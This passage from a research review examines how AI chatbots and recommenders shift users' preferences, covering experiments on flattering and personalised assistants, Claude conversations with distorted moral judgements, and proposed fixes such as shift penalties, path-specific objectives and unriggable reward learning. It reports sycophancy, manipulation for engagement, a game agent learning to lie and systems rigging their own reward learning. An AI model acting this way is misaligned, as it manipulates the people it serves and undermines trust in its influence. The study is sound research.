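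How long the shift lasted is also unknown, since the last survey came at the end of the 28 days. The evidence is also limited to survey answers, and Shi and colleagues note that they did not record whom people actually turned to. Still, the shift was present after a month of daily use, unlike the change in values that faded before the next task.

The researchers also found that participants whose chatbot more often validated their feelings, showed affection or expressed empathy were more likely to choose an AI at the end, and those who received more empathy were less likely to choose a human. These correlations don't show that the chatbot's behavior caused the choices, because someone who is already warming to the chatbot may tell it more about her feelings and so receive more validation.

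### Weeks with a flattering assistant

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of validation in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* by instructing one version of GPT-4o to agree with users, one to stay neutral and one to challenge them. They randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to one of these versions or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics on which agreement could be a bad idea, so their results probably overstate the effect of flattery in ordinary use.

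The main measure was how much more inclined people were to seek personal advice from friends and family than from their chatbot. This gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the flattering version than with the neutral one (d = 0.19). The difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks. People who used the flattering version were also less satisfied with their real-world social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7, d = 0.20), although they spent as much time with other people as before.

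Both effects are small, but they can be attributed to flattery because the comparison group had the same number of conversations with the same model, and only the flattery differed. This makes the study the best of these for showing that a particular trait of an assistant caused a change. Nobody followed the participants after the third week, so the study doesn't show whether the effects lasted longer. The researchers found no effect on how understood people felt by others or on how humble they were about their own opinions. Other people seemed less understanding only in comparison with the chatbot.

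One might expect personalisation to do more, since an assistant that remembers someone can adapt to her. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. The chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations for one group, a profile drawn from a questionnaire for another, and no personal information for the control group.

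Participants felt closer to the chatbot with each session and found it more competent and useful, but these views changed no more among those with a personalised chatbot than among the rest. Personalisation reduced some kinds of influence. In the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined than the control group to take the chatbot's advice (d = −0.35 and −0.41), though one of them had no earlier conversations for the chatbot to draw on. The researchers suspect the chatbot's instructions to personalise explain this difference.

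After the five days, people in the control and memory groups were less comfortable asking other people for advice than before, but those whose chatbot used the questionnaire were not. The researchers guess that a chatbot drawing on a file of facts seems more like a machine, so people are less likely to use it in place of a friend, but the experiment can't test this.

Akbulut and colleagues attribute most of the changes to repeated exposure. But without a group that used no AI, they can't rule out that five days of questions about relationships, or growing used to the questionnaires, caused some of them. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 users of AI companions chat once a week with an unfamiliar chatbot, and by the third week people saw it much as they saw their own companions. This study also had no comparison group, and it measured how people perceived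 the chatbot, which may change without any change in what they want from it.

In a finding especially relevant to value learners, Akbulut and colleagues reported that people talking to a chatbot that remembered them revealed more about themselves from session to session. This increase was faster than in the control group, though people did not report revealing more when asked. Williams and colleagues' simulated chatbot used this kind of information to pick out the users it could exploit.

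### Does anything reward the change?

The experiments so far can show that an assistant influenced people. None of them trained the assistant to do so, and the models' behavior came from instructions or earlier training. Evidence about whether rewards encourage such influence has to come from people's choices and ratings.

Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people talk briefly to all three versions of the chatbot, without labels, and pick one to continue with. The flattering version was picked by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. These people mostly said that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than those who picked another version to say that its advice was the most useful. A developer who tested these versions and kept the most popular would therefore release the one that shifted people towards asking AI for advice, much as users'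 approval pushed OpenAI's GPT-4o into flattery.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) offers a second piece of evidence, from 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers used automated classifiers to find conversations in which users handed their moral judgements to the assistant, for example by asking it to judge whether a partner was abusive, and accepted its verdicts. They call this a potential for distorted value judgements, and its severe form appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate potential for distorted beliefs, values or actions.

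The researchers also looked for cases where this potential had been realized. For beliefs, they found cases such as users who acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed (0.048% of conversations). For actions, they found cases such as users who sent a message Claude had written and then regretted it because it did not feel like their own (0.018%). They found no cases for value judgements.

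The absence of reported value changes is nearly uninformative, because the method can detect a change only if the user recognises it and mentions it in the same conversation. Someone who has adopted the assistant's judgments of her partner without noticing would have nothing to report. The researchers acknowledge this, comparing the process to people who lose themselves in a relationship and notice only years later. They therefore have no evidence that anyone's values changed. They also have no evidence about causes, because they observed conversations without assigning users to different conditions.

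In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received thumbs-up ratings more often than usual. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and found that it sometimes gave a higher score to the answer with more potential for distortion. Training on user ratings or on this reward model would therefore sometimes reinforce an assistant for making people's moral judgements for them. However, people may simply like being told they are right. The researchers also consider it possible that users wanted someone else to decide all along.

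| Study | Did preferences move? | Did the system cause it? | Does training reward it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | Yes, opinions on current issues | Yes, when switched on | Not tested |
| Rahman and colleagues | Yes, for one task | Yes, compared with reading AI text | Not tested |
| Shi and colleagues, five-minute chats | Yes, mostly after talking to a human | Partly | Not tested |
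| Shi and colleagues, 28 days | Yes | Probably, through personal conversations | Not tested |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Yes, slightly | Yes, through flattery | Partly: most people chose flattery |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Yes | Unclear, with no group that went without AI | Not tested |
| Sharma and colleagues | Not observed | Not tested | Partly: higher ratings |

Flattery that people like from the first day raises the score whether or not it changes them. Carroll and colleagues' theorem requires the score to be higher once people have changed, and evidence for that is missing.

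Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study offers a rough test of whether a system trained on people's ratings gains from changing them. Over the sessions, people's sense of being understood rose faster with the flattering chatbot than with the neutral one. But the flattered group's other ratings after each session, such as how good the conversation made them feel, stayed level or fell slightly. A system trained on those other ratings would have gained from flattering people, but little or nothing extra from having changed them.

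The effect on use may be different, since people who had come to prefer an AI for their personal troubles would presumably talk to it about them more often. The experiments can't confirm this because Ibrahim and colleagues fixed the number of sessions in advance, and Shi and colleagues told people to talk to ChatGPT every day.

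## Can a system be trained not to exploit its influence?

Developers could try to remove a system's incentive to change users before there is proof that deployed systems act on it. A shorter optimisation horizon rules out some kinds of influence but makes others rewarding. Neither context swapping nor filtering the training data worked reliably in the experiments. *MONA* (2025) combines short-horizon optimisation with approval based on longer-term consequences, which helps only if the system can't influence whoever gives the approval. Other remedies change what the system gets credit for, or how it learns what people want.

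### Forecasting and penalising shifts

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that developers forecast how a new recommender would change its users' preferences before they release it. The forecast uses records that platforms already keep of the items each user saw at each step and the one she chose. A neural network learns from these records to predict a user's next choice. It first estimates her current preferences, and a fixed rule then converts the estimate into choice probabilities, assuming that people are more likely to pick what they like more. The estimates change as her history grows, so the network learns how preferences shift without anyone specifying the process. To test a new recommender, developers let it fill a page for a simulated user, draw a choice from the predicted probabilities, add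 the page and the choice to her history, and repeat.

A forecast doesn't tell developers which changes to avoid. Carroll and colleagues don't try to list the bad ones. Instead they name two ways for preferences to develop that they trust to be fairly harmless, which they call safe shifts, and penalise departures from them. One is no change at all. The other is whatever would happen if a recommender picked items at random, which stands in for having no recommender. At each step, the system then earns

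r(u_now) + r(u_initial) + r(u_random)

Here r(u) is the engagement that the chosen item would get from someone with preferences u. The three terms use the preferences the user has now, those she began with, and those she would have had by this point under a random recommender. If a recommender has turned a gardening enthusiast into a boxing fan, the first term rewards it for showing her boxing, but the second doesn't.

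The researchers tested this on simulated users because they could check the forecasts against true preferences only in simulation. They represented each user's preferences as an angle, starting near 130°. They built in attraction points at 80° and 270°, where users chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. The scores below are totals over a run, averaged over 1,000 runs.

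| Training | Engagement | Scored by initial preferences | Scored by preferences under a random recommender | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, long-horizon training got the most engagement by driving users to one region of the scale. What it showed them was worth roughly nothing by their initial preferences. The short-sighted recommender pushed users the same way, but less strongly. Adding the penalty to long-horizon training reduced engagement by almost 30%, a drop the researchers call slight, though a company might disagree. The gap between 16.05 and 6.33 is less impressive than it looks, because the penalised system was trained on exactly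 the sum that the combined measure reports. The separate columns are better evidence that the penalty kept users closer to both safe shifts.

These systems trained directly on the simulated users. A real company would rather train on the forecast, to avoid experimenting on people. When the researchers trained on the forecast, the penalised system still scored 15.52 on the combined measure and the unpenalised one 3.36. However, the forecast overestimated the scores of unpenalised systems, giving the long-horizon one in the table 8.91 when its true score was 6.33. It still ranked the systems correctly, so it could help a company choose between two candidates, but a company that released every system above a fixed score might release a bad one.

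Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and they note that not every real setting will be like this. Real preferences also depend on beliefs about the world, so forecasting them would probably require far more varied data. A platform can check its predictions of what people click, but it never observes the preferences it infers from those clicks.

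The researchers' list of safe shifts is also short, so the penalty applies to good changes as well as bad ones. Someone who discovers opera through a recommender departs from both benchmarks, just as someone who discovers conspiracy theories does. The researchers accept this for the sake of caution, and suggest treating a large departure as a reason to investigate.

In the 2024 paper that introduced Alice and Bob, Carroll and colleagues raise a harder objection, that scoring a system by a person's natural preferences can still reward influence. Clickbait is one of their cases. Suppose that a user who saw only ordinary news would keep trusting the site. A recommender scored only by this imagined user's preferences would serve clickbait forever, because the clickbait lowers the real user's trust but leaves the imagined user's trust unchanged. They also consider forbidding any departure from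 how preferences would naturally evolve, but in most of their examples the only acceptable policy was then to do nothing.

*Constructive Alignment* replaces the penalty with a budget. At each step, designers would measure the distance between the preferences they expect under the system and those they expect under some baseline. They would cap both the distance at any one moment and the sum of the distances over time. The framework has not yet been tested in experiments. A lasting shift counts toward the sum again at every step, so a shift of 0.2 would exhaust a budget of 10 in 50 steps, even if the person was glad of it. Because the distance is between averages, a recommender that pushed half its users to the left and half equally far to the right would register no shift if designers applied the cap to the whole group.

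Users can also limit a recommender's influence themselves. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) analyses a mathematical model of someone whose opinions drift as she follows recommendations. If she keeps clicking at the same rate, she keeps enjoying the service, but her opinions shift permanently. If she gradually stops clicking, she ends up closer to her original opinions. People who care enough about keeping their opinions are better off gradually stopping, even though it means giving up the service.

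### Giving no credit for changing people

A penalty discourages shifts in people's preferences whether or not the system gains from them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes removing only the gain. The system can still affect people, but it gets no credit for reward that comes through changing them. The method applies to "delicate" parts of the environment, where a good reward is hard to specify and deliberate harm is easy to do. A person's political beliefs may be an example.

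Farquhar and colleagues illustrate their method with a robot that earns points for reaching an ice cream. The long path earns 1 point because the ice cream melts before the robot arrives. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, beside a river. An ordinary system learns to push the person into the river and take the short path. Their method instead computes the robot's score as if the person had stayed put. The short path is then blocked in the calculation whatever the robot does, so pushing gains nothing and the robot takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the robot takes the short path.

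In general, let Z(a) be the delicate state that follows from the system's action a, and Z(ā) the state that would have followed from a default action ā. The two objectives are then

- ordinary: reward(a, Z(a))
- path-specific: reward(a, Z(ā))

The action still affects everything else that determines the reward. In Kasirzadeh and Evans' diagram, this keeps the chain from recommendation to click and cuts the chain that runs through the user's opinions. In Bob's case, ten steps of conspiracy content earned 800 points when scored moment by moment. If the calculation holds him in his natural state, each step earns −100, for a total of −1,000.

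To compute Z(ā), designers can simulate how the person would develop under a policy they trust, use a simple rule for how such preferences usually develop, or freeze the preferences where they are. Each method starts from the person's state at the time of the decision, so it doesn't correct for earlier influence. Suppose the system accidentally shows Bob conspiracy content once, and he then wants more. Its next decision starts from his changed preferences, so it shows him more. The system had no incentive to change Bob's preferences, but it now reinforces the change. Similarly, the robot takes the short path if it has knocked the person into the river by mistake. Farquhar and colleagues think this responsiveness is often desirable, but it is more appropriate in the river case than when the system has changed a person's opinions.

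They tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, again with population-based training. They treated users' interests as delicate but let the system influence users' loyalty to the site, reasoning that a site may earn loyalty through good service. They compared recommenders by scoring each one as if users' interests had not changed, had developed under random recommendations, or had followed a simple rule. All three versions slowed the drift in interests by similar amounts. Accuracy was about the same as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

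Users' interests still drifted, and even completely random recommendations caused some drift. The drift is built into the simulated users, and an accurate recommender speeds it up by showing them the same topics more often. The method removes the incentive to change people, but this drift didn't depend on an incentive.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it rarely do harm. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and are exposed to many different influences. The experiment on X is some evidence against this, since the algorithmic feed shifted users' opinions on current issues. If those shifts didn't help the algorithm meet its objective, path-specific training would not have prevented them.

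The method also requires designers to have a causal diagram of how the system affects people and some way of observing beliefs and tastes. Experiments can't reveal path-specific effects over more than one step without further assumptions, so designers have to estimate them in simulation. Someone also has to decide what is delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. For example, treating trust in a news site as delicate would bring back the clickbait problem, because the recommender would no longer lose anything when users stopped trusting the site.

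Giving a system no credit for effects that pass through a person's mind removes the incentive for good influence as well as bad. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) shows this with a small game. One player sees a number and sends a signal to a partner, who has to guess it. The first player normally earns points when the guess is right, but in one round in ten it earns more if the partner guesses a particular wrong number. Ordinary training produces a player that lies in those rounds. Path-specific training gives the player no credit for anything the partner does, so every signal earns the same and the player learns neither to lie nor to signal honestly. A tutoring program trained this way would have the same problem, because everything it achieves comes through its pupils' beliefs.

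Sahbane and colleagues' alternative is shielding, which starts training from a policy that the designers know to be honest and replaces it with a higher-scoring one only if the new policy passes a test for deception. This produced the best honest policy in the guessing game, and also in a second game where path-specific training had worked. But the test checks every possible situation, which is feasible only because the games are tiny. The test also needs a fact to check beliefs against, such as whether the number in the game is 2, and there is no similar fact about whether Alice should like fast food.

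### Learning a reward function without rigging it

The system in the Bob example knows how each version of Bob would score its actions, but a value learner has to find this out, and its actions can affect what it finds. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that learn a reward function while optimising it. In its running example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as her reward function. Banking is easier, so she gets a reward of 10 under the banker's reward function and 1 under the doctor's.

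A learning process here is any rule that turns the history of what a system has done and seen into probabilities for different reward functions. It is *unriggable* if the average reward function it will arrive at is the same however the system behaves. It is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the system cannot change, so that behaviour can uncover these facts but not create them:

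P(R | history) = sum over possible worlds w of P(R | w) × P(w | history)

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but not every unriggable process is uninfluenceable. The child's situation depends on what her parents would say.

| What the parents would say | What happens when she chooses whom to ask | Kind of process |
|---|---|---|
| The same thing, with banker and doctor equally likely | She finds out their shared answer | Uninfluenceable |
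| Banker or doctor with equal chances, each independently of the other | Her odds are even either way, but if they disagree, her choice settles the matter | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother is certain to say banker and the father doctor | She picks her own reward function | Riggable |

In the riggable case, the child asks her mother and gets the reward of 10. She would do so even if asking her mother lost her a point under both reward functions, because 9 is still more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process can, with a suitable relabeling of the reward functions, similarly lead the system to choose a course that is worse by every reward function it might learn.

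A riggable system may also avoid learning. The researchers trained one in a small grid where it could ask a parent, walk to some money or walk to a stethoscope, and where both parents were certain to say doctor. Until it asked, its reward function was an even mixture of the reward functions for the two careers, which valued the money at about 5, so it walked to the money without ever asking. It scored −0.1 on the doctor's reward function, when it could have scored 0.9.

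A system can still exploit its influence over an unriggable process, in a subtler way. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a system plays white or black at chess, and it earns a point if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it earns the point if its side loses. "White should win" and "black should win" are equally likely to be its reward function either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the system reverses the rule.

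A recommender that infers tastes from clicks is like the child who knows what each parent will say. If it shows Bob nothing unusual, his clicks will indicate natural Bob's reward function, which gives at most 10 per step. If it shows him conspiracy content, his clicks will soon indicate influenced Bob's reward function, which gives 100. The average reward function the recommender learns depends on its own actions, so the learning process is riggable, and therefore also influenceable.

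The recommender could meet the conditions by treating clicks only as evidence about a fixed fact, such as what Bob liked on the day he joined. But it would then have to work out how much of each click was due to its own earlier recommendations, and it would keep serving tastes he had outgrown. Kasirzadeh and Evans discuss a similar design, in which developers first model a user's preferences and then reward the recommender for the engagement that the model predicts, whatever the user does. If a user became interested in politics on her own, the recommender would still show her very little of it. Updating the model from her behaviour would solve that, but the recommender's influence on her behaviour would then affect the model again.

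A recommender that earns a point per click doesn't learn a reward function, so it trivially meets both of Armstrong and colleagues' conditions. It can still gain by turning Bob into someone who clicks more, because the conditions protect only against a system biasing its own learning about what people want.

Developers of AI assistants already freeze preferences for short periods. Han and colleagues trained their reward model on heart reactions to past conversations, then tuned the chatbot against the finished model, so nothing the chatbot did during tuning could change how the model scored its replies. This protection lasts for only one round, because if the developers later retrain the reward model on new reactions, those will come from people who have been talking to the tuned chatbot. Carroll and colleagues (2024) make the related point that someone whose preferences a system has locked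 in may ask for them to stay as they are.

Armstrong and colleagues propose a general repair, in which the learning process uses the reward function that the system would have learned by following some default policy. They explain the idea with an envelope. If a system is told to maximise the reward function that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it can't influence that function. If it is told to maximise whatever function will be in the envelope an hour from now, it can write its own. But if it is told to maximise the function that would have been in the envelope an hour from now had nobody switched the system on, writing its own achieves nothing.

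The repair worked in the grid. When the parents' answers were independent, the ordinary system asked the father, because he was closer, and scored 2.45 on average by the correct reward function. The repaired system walked further to ask the mother and scored 5.0. But the mother's answer was correct only because the researchers had chosen a default policy of walking to her. If the default had been to visit the father, his answer would have been correct.

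Armstrong and colleagues also note that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so the repair would require designers to settle a great deal in advance. That is hard to reconcile with letting Alice correct an assistant that has misunderstood her.

### What would she have wanted without the system?

The random recommender, the default action and the envelope all approximate a person the system hasn't influenced. Researchers trying to stop robots from causing unwanted side effects need a similar benchmark, and they have found problems with each of the obvious choices.

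The simplest way to measure a system's influence is to compare the world with how it was when the system started. *Low impact agency* (2023) rejects this because it gives the system a reason to reverse changes caused by other people or nature, a problem called interference. For example, if a friend got Alice interested in cycling, an assistant judged against her original preferences would gain by talking her out of it, which is a form of lock-in.

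Designers could instead compare the world with how it would be now if the system had never acted. This allows natural change, but it can lead to offsetting, in which the system collects its reward and then undoes what it did. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) discusses when offsetting is a fault and when it isn't. An assistant that had helped Alice to enjoy healthy food could reduce its penalty by bringing back her old tastes, but if it had accidentally made her anxious about eating, it would be right to undo that. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) suggests relying on the system's main reward to mark which effects are part of the task. That seems reasonable for a robot carrying boxes, but designers turned to this kind of comparison for preferences because they couldn't say which changes the reward should favor.

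A third choice, the stepwise baseline, compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses this baseline for an agent that estimates the consequences of an action before taking it, because it doesn't penalise one action repeatedly. The baseline also removes every reason to offset the effects of earlier actions, including good reasons. Once the assistant had given Alice a fast-food habit, a forecast of what she would want without further interference would include the habit, so the assistant would have no reason to help her break it.

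Doing nothing may not be safe. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) observes that when inaction is the default, a system is not penalized for harm that would also have happened if it had done nothing. For a car, following the road would be a better default than leaving the controls alone, but such a default is hard to define for tasks in general.

Recommenders have no obvious way of doing nothing, so in 2022 Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations as a stand-in. They wanted to know how someone's preferences would develop if she could see and take in everything available and fully control the process, but no such person exists to supply the data. Their random recommender wasn't neutral. Simulated users who saw random items stayed more spread out than the rest, but they also drifted, towards the opposite attraction point from the one the trained recommenders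 favoured. On a real site, random items would also reflect whatever creators had uploaded, so if most of the videos were about politics, the "natural" user would be watching a lot of politics.

It is no easier to say what Alice would have wanted without her assistant. She might have asked a friend, searched the web, used a competitor's assistant or not asked anyone, and each would have left her wanting slightly different things. A randomised trial would measure only the assistant's average effect. Carroll and colleagues' forecasting method produces an estimate for each user, but it learns from people whom earlier recommenders have influenced. In 2024 they still defended the do-nothing benchmark as useful for theory, and argued that developers should be more cautious about influence where the benchmark is especially hard to define.

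Even a perfect forecast of what a person would want without the system's influence might be the wrong standard. *Constructive Alignment* gives addiction, discrimination and violence as cases where a no-intervention baseline falls short, because people's existing preferences are part of the problem. A system that helped someone stop gambling would be using up its influence budget. For education, the framework suggests comparing a system with a human tutor instead of with no teaching. A good tutor changes what pupils want, so designers who adopt this benchmark have already accepted some influence.

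## Which of a person's changing preferences should the system serve?

A designer who penalises preference shifts, or gives a system no credit for causing them, has already chosen a version of the person to protect. It might be the person as she was when she signed up, or as she would have become under random recommendations. Carroll and colleagues treat this choice as the central problem in their 2024 paper. They compare eight objectives, each with a different rule for which version of the person's preferences to use when scoring each of the system's steps.

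Some shorthand makes the rules easier to compare. Let r_t(θ) be the score the person would give step t if she were in cognitive state θ. She starts in state θ₀, is in state θ_t at step t, and ends in state θ_H after H steps. Σ means the sum over all the steps.

The rules can be tested on two invented users, Bob and Derek. In his natural state, Bob scores inaction 10 and conspiracy content −100. Once the content has influenced him, he scores inaction −100 and the content 100. Carroll and colleagues adapted Derek from *Reasons and Persons*, a 1984 book by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He has done nothing about it, though his AI assistant could motivate him to. If it does, he will dislike the life and score each step of it −10. If the assistant then stops encouraging him, he will go back to wanting to be a poet but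 doing nothing about it.

| Objective | What the system maximises, on average | Best policy for Bob | Best policy for Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ r_t(θ_t) | Show the content | Leave him alone |
| Final reward | Σ r_t(θ_H) | Show the content | Encourage him until the last step, then stop |
| Initial reward | Σ r_t(θ₀) | Do nothing (but show the content if he starts out influenced) | Encourage him |
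| Natural shifts reward | Σ r_t(θ), averaged over the states θ he might have been in at step t without the system | Do nothing | Encourage him |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ r_t(θ_t), using only policies that leave the natural evolution of his preferences unchanged | Do nothing | Leave him alone |
| Myopic reward | r_t(θ_t) for the next step only | Give him whatever he wants now | Encourage him |
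| Privileged reward | Σ r_t(θ*) for one chosen state θ* | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | No single sum: for every state θ he could reach, Σ r_t(θ) must be at least as high as under inaction | Do nothing | Leave him alone |

Where several policies are equally good by an objective, Carroll and colleagues list the one that looks worst to them.

### Following the person as she changes

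Real-time reward scores each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment. A system that maximizes it over three or more steps turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but leaves Derek alone because he would be miserable after the change. So real-time reward protects people from changes they would dislike afterwards, but not from changes they would come to like.

Final reward relies on hindsight, and people often judge an experience better once it is over. Someone who has finished a difficult course, for example, may understand its value better than she did in the first week. But the system may have produced the preferences used for the final judgment. The final Bob scores every step of conspiracy content at 100, and the original Bob's objection counts for nothing, so showing him the content is the best policy under final reward.

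The result for Derek is stranger. The best policy is to keep him writing poetry until the last step and then stop, so that he recovers his old ambition in time to look back and admire a life he disliked the whole time he was living it.

Carroll and colleagues think that the usual way of training AI assistants resembles final reward, since annotators judge answers after reading them. An assistant can then gain by winning over the annotator through flattery, an air of authority or leaving things out. (The annotator is usually not the person who will later use the assistant, so the incentive is to influence one person and the effects fall on another.)

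With a myopic reward, the system optimizes only for the current step. This protects Bob while he is in his natural state, but if he has already become a conspiracy theorist, the system shows him more conspiracy content. Optimizing one step at a time also has its usual faults, such as encouraging clickbait.

### Holding people to what they first wanted

Initial reward scores the system only on what the person wanted at the start. This seems to remove the problem altogether, because the system gains nothing by giving her preferences that are easier to satisfy. Developers do something similar when they learn a model of someone's preferences once and then train a system against it for a long time.

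The objection is lock-in, which means holding a person to preferences she had earlier or would otherwise have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues take the term from writers who worry about a whole society getting stuck with its present values, and apply it to one person using one system. In one of their examples, a therapy chatbot's user at first endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. If the chatbot were trained on his initial preferences, it would go on encouraging those patterns, even if he would have come to question them by himself. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his preferences, the best policy by those preferences is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he recovers.

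Lock-in can happen without persuasion. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a robot that helps someone play *Overcooked*, a cooking game. The player can put onions in pots or deliver finished soups, and she enjoys each job more the more she does it. Apart from the team's score, she starts out caring only about deliveries. Putting one onion in a pot would take her halfway to caring only about onions, and she would then want to spend her time differently. A robot that serves her initial preferences therefore has reason to block her from ever putting an onion in a pot, even when doing so would raise the team's score with almost no effort.

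A robot that serves her real-time preferences has the opposite incentive. Each soup takes three onions but only one delivery, so a player who enjoys onions has more to enjoy than one who enjoys deliveries. The robot could block the plates until she gave up and started on the onions.

Serving a person's initial preferences can also push her away from them when the outcome she wants would change her. The ambitious Derek scores a poet's life highest, so the assistant encourages him to become a poet, and he stops wanting to be one. The assistant keeps encouraging him because his new opinion doesn't affect its score. Carroll and colleagues point out that there is no limit to how bad this can get for the later person. The best policy would be the same even if the unhappy poet's score were −1,000 a step.

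A second, admittedly less plausible example uses numbers. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI system can raise his target, but only by making him more anxious about dehydration. To get him to two units, which is what he originally wanted, the system has to make him want three. By his original preferences, his score rises from −1 to 0. By his new preferences, it is −5, because he is now anxious and still missing his target.

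### The natural self and the ideal self

Natural shifts reward is meant to avoid lock-in by letting the preferences used to judge outcomes change over time, but only as they would have changed without the system. Doubts that the therapy user was going to have anyway would count. A life without the system is hard to define, and Derek's case shows another problem. Without the assistant, he would go on wanting to be a poet and never try it. Those preferences favour poetry at every step, so the assistant makes him a poet. But they are a poor guide to whether a poet's life is good for him, because he would have formed them without finding out what it is like.

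The objective also requires the system to serve a person's cruel or self-destructive preferences, without trying to improve them, if those preferences would naturally have stayed that way.

Constrained real-time reward goes further and forbids the system to change how the person's preferences develop in any way. Within that limit, the system serves what the person wants at each moment. Both Bob and Derek are safe, but only because the system does nothing. A maths tutor that obeyed the constraint could not lead a pupil to enjoy maths.

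Privileged reward lets designers choose which version of a person's preferences to treat as correct. They might choose her preferences after correcting for known biases, or the preferences of an idealised version of her. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a 2004 proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a well-known example of the second option, although it concerns humanity as a whole. It is based on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Nobody can put a real person in that state and ask her, so designers have to guess what she would say, and their own values will affect the guess.

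Choosing the right judge is easy in a toy example, where most people would pick natural Bob over influenced Bob. It is harder for a social media recommender, which affects people's hobbies, travel plans and politics all at once. Its designers would have to pick the right version of each user for every kind of influence. The chosen judge may also favour a life that changes the person, as the ambitious Derek does.

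### A veto for every possible self

The eighth objective, ParetoUD, avoids choosing a judge. Carroll and colleagues call a policy unambiguously desirable (the UD in the name) if every version of the person that the system could bring about thinks it at least as good as having no system. For every reachable state θ,

expected Σ r_t(θ) under the policy ≥ expected Σ r_t(θ) if the system does nothing

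Among the policies that pass, the system picks a Pareto efficient one, meaning that no other passing policy scores higher for one version without scoring lower for another. The test resembles one that the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed in 2022 for nudges, which are small changes in how institutions present choices to steer people. He suggested that people should agree both before and after a nudge that it is good for them.

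ParetoUD works well when all versions of a person dislike the status quo. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The present Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all rank staying stuck as worst, so the system may encourage either career. It has no basis for preferring one, since the method never compares one version's scores with another's. Carroll and colleagues consider this an advantage, because nobody knows whether a 10 from one version means the same as a 10 from another.

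In Bob's case, the veto rules out showing him conspiracy content even once. Each showing lowers natural Bob's total by 110 points, so it fails the test however much influenced Bob would enjoy it. An action that one version dislikes can pass only if it brings that same version a gain elsewhere, and in a simple conflict like Bob's there is no such gain.

This caution gets worse as systems become more capable, because an action is ruled out if any version of the user that the system could create would object to it, even if the system never creates that version. A system that could turn its user into almost anyone must satisfy nearly all of those versions, including ones she would find appalling. The more they disagree, the more likely it is that doing nothing is the only option they would all accept.

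Yet ParetoUD isn't always cautious enough. In Charlie's case, Carroll and colleagues list making him want three units of water as the best policy, though they mark it as hard to assess. Every version of Charlie would rather he drank two units than one. Anxiety makes the anxious Charlie worse off, but he would be just as anxious whichever amount he drank, so his anxiety doesn't affect the comparison. No version's preference between the outcomes accounts for the harm of becoming that version.

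### Why no formula gets every case right

Diana, the tired woman whose AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, has the same payoffs as Bob. Any rule that depends only on the payoffs must treat the two alike, so one that forbids converting Bob also forbids nudging Diana. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system placed at random in one situation or the other. If nudging Diana is right and converting Bob is wrong, any objective will lead the system to do the wrong thing in one of them.

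One could reply that the model leaves out how Diana and Bob feel about being pushed. Perhaps Diana would say, if asked, that she likes it, and Bob would say that he doesn't. Including that information would make the two cases different. Carroll and colleagues accept that their models are incomplete in this way, but doubt that designers can learn everything relevant from people and include it in the scores. They also accept that people may disagree about Diana, since she may want to be left in peace and a trainer that overrides her may be paternalistic.

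They conclude that designers must either be very conservative, and so treat inaction as special, or make contestable judgements about which influence is acceptable. They remain fairly hopeful, because people help their friends and children tolerably well as they change, without a theory of how to do it.

### Past desires and lives not led

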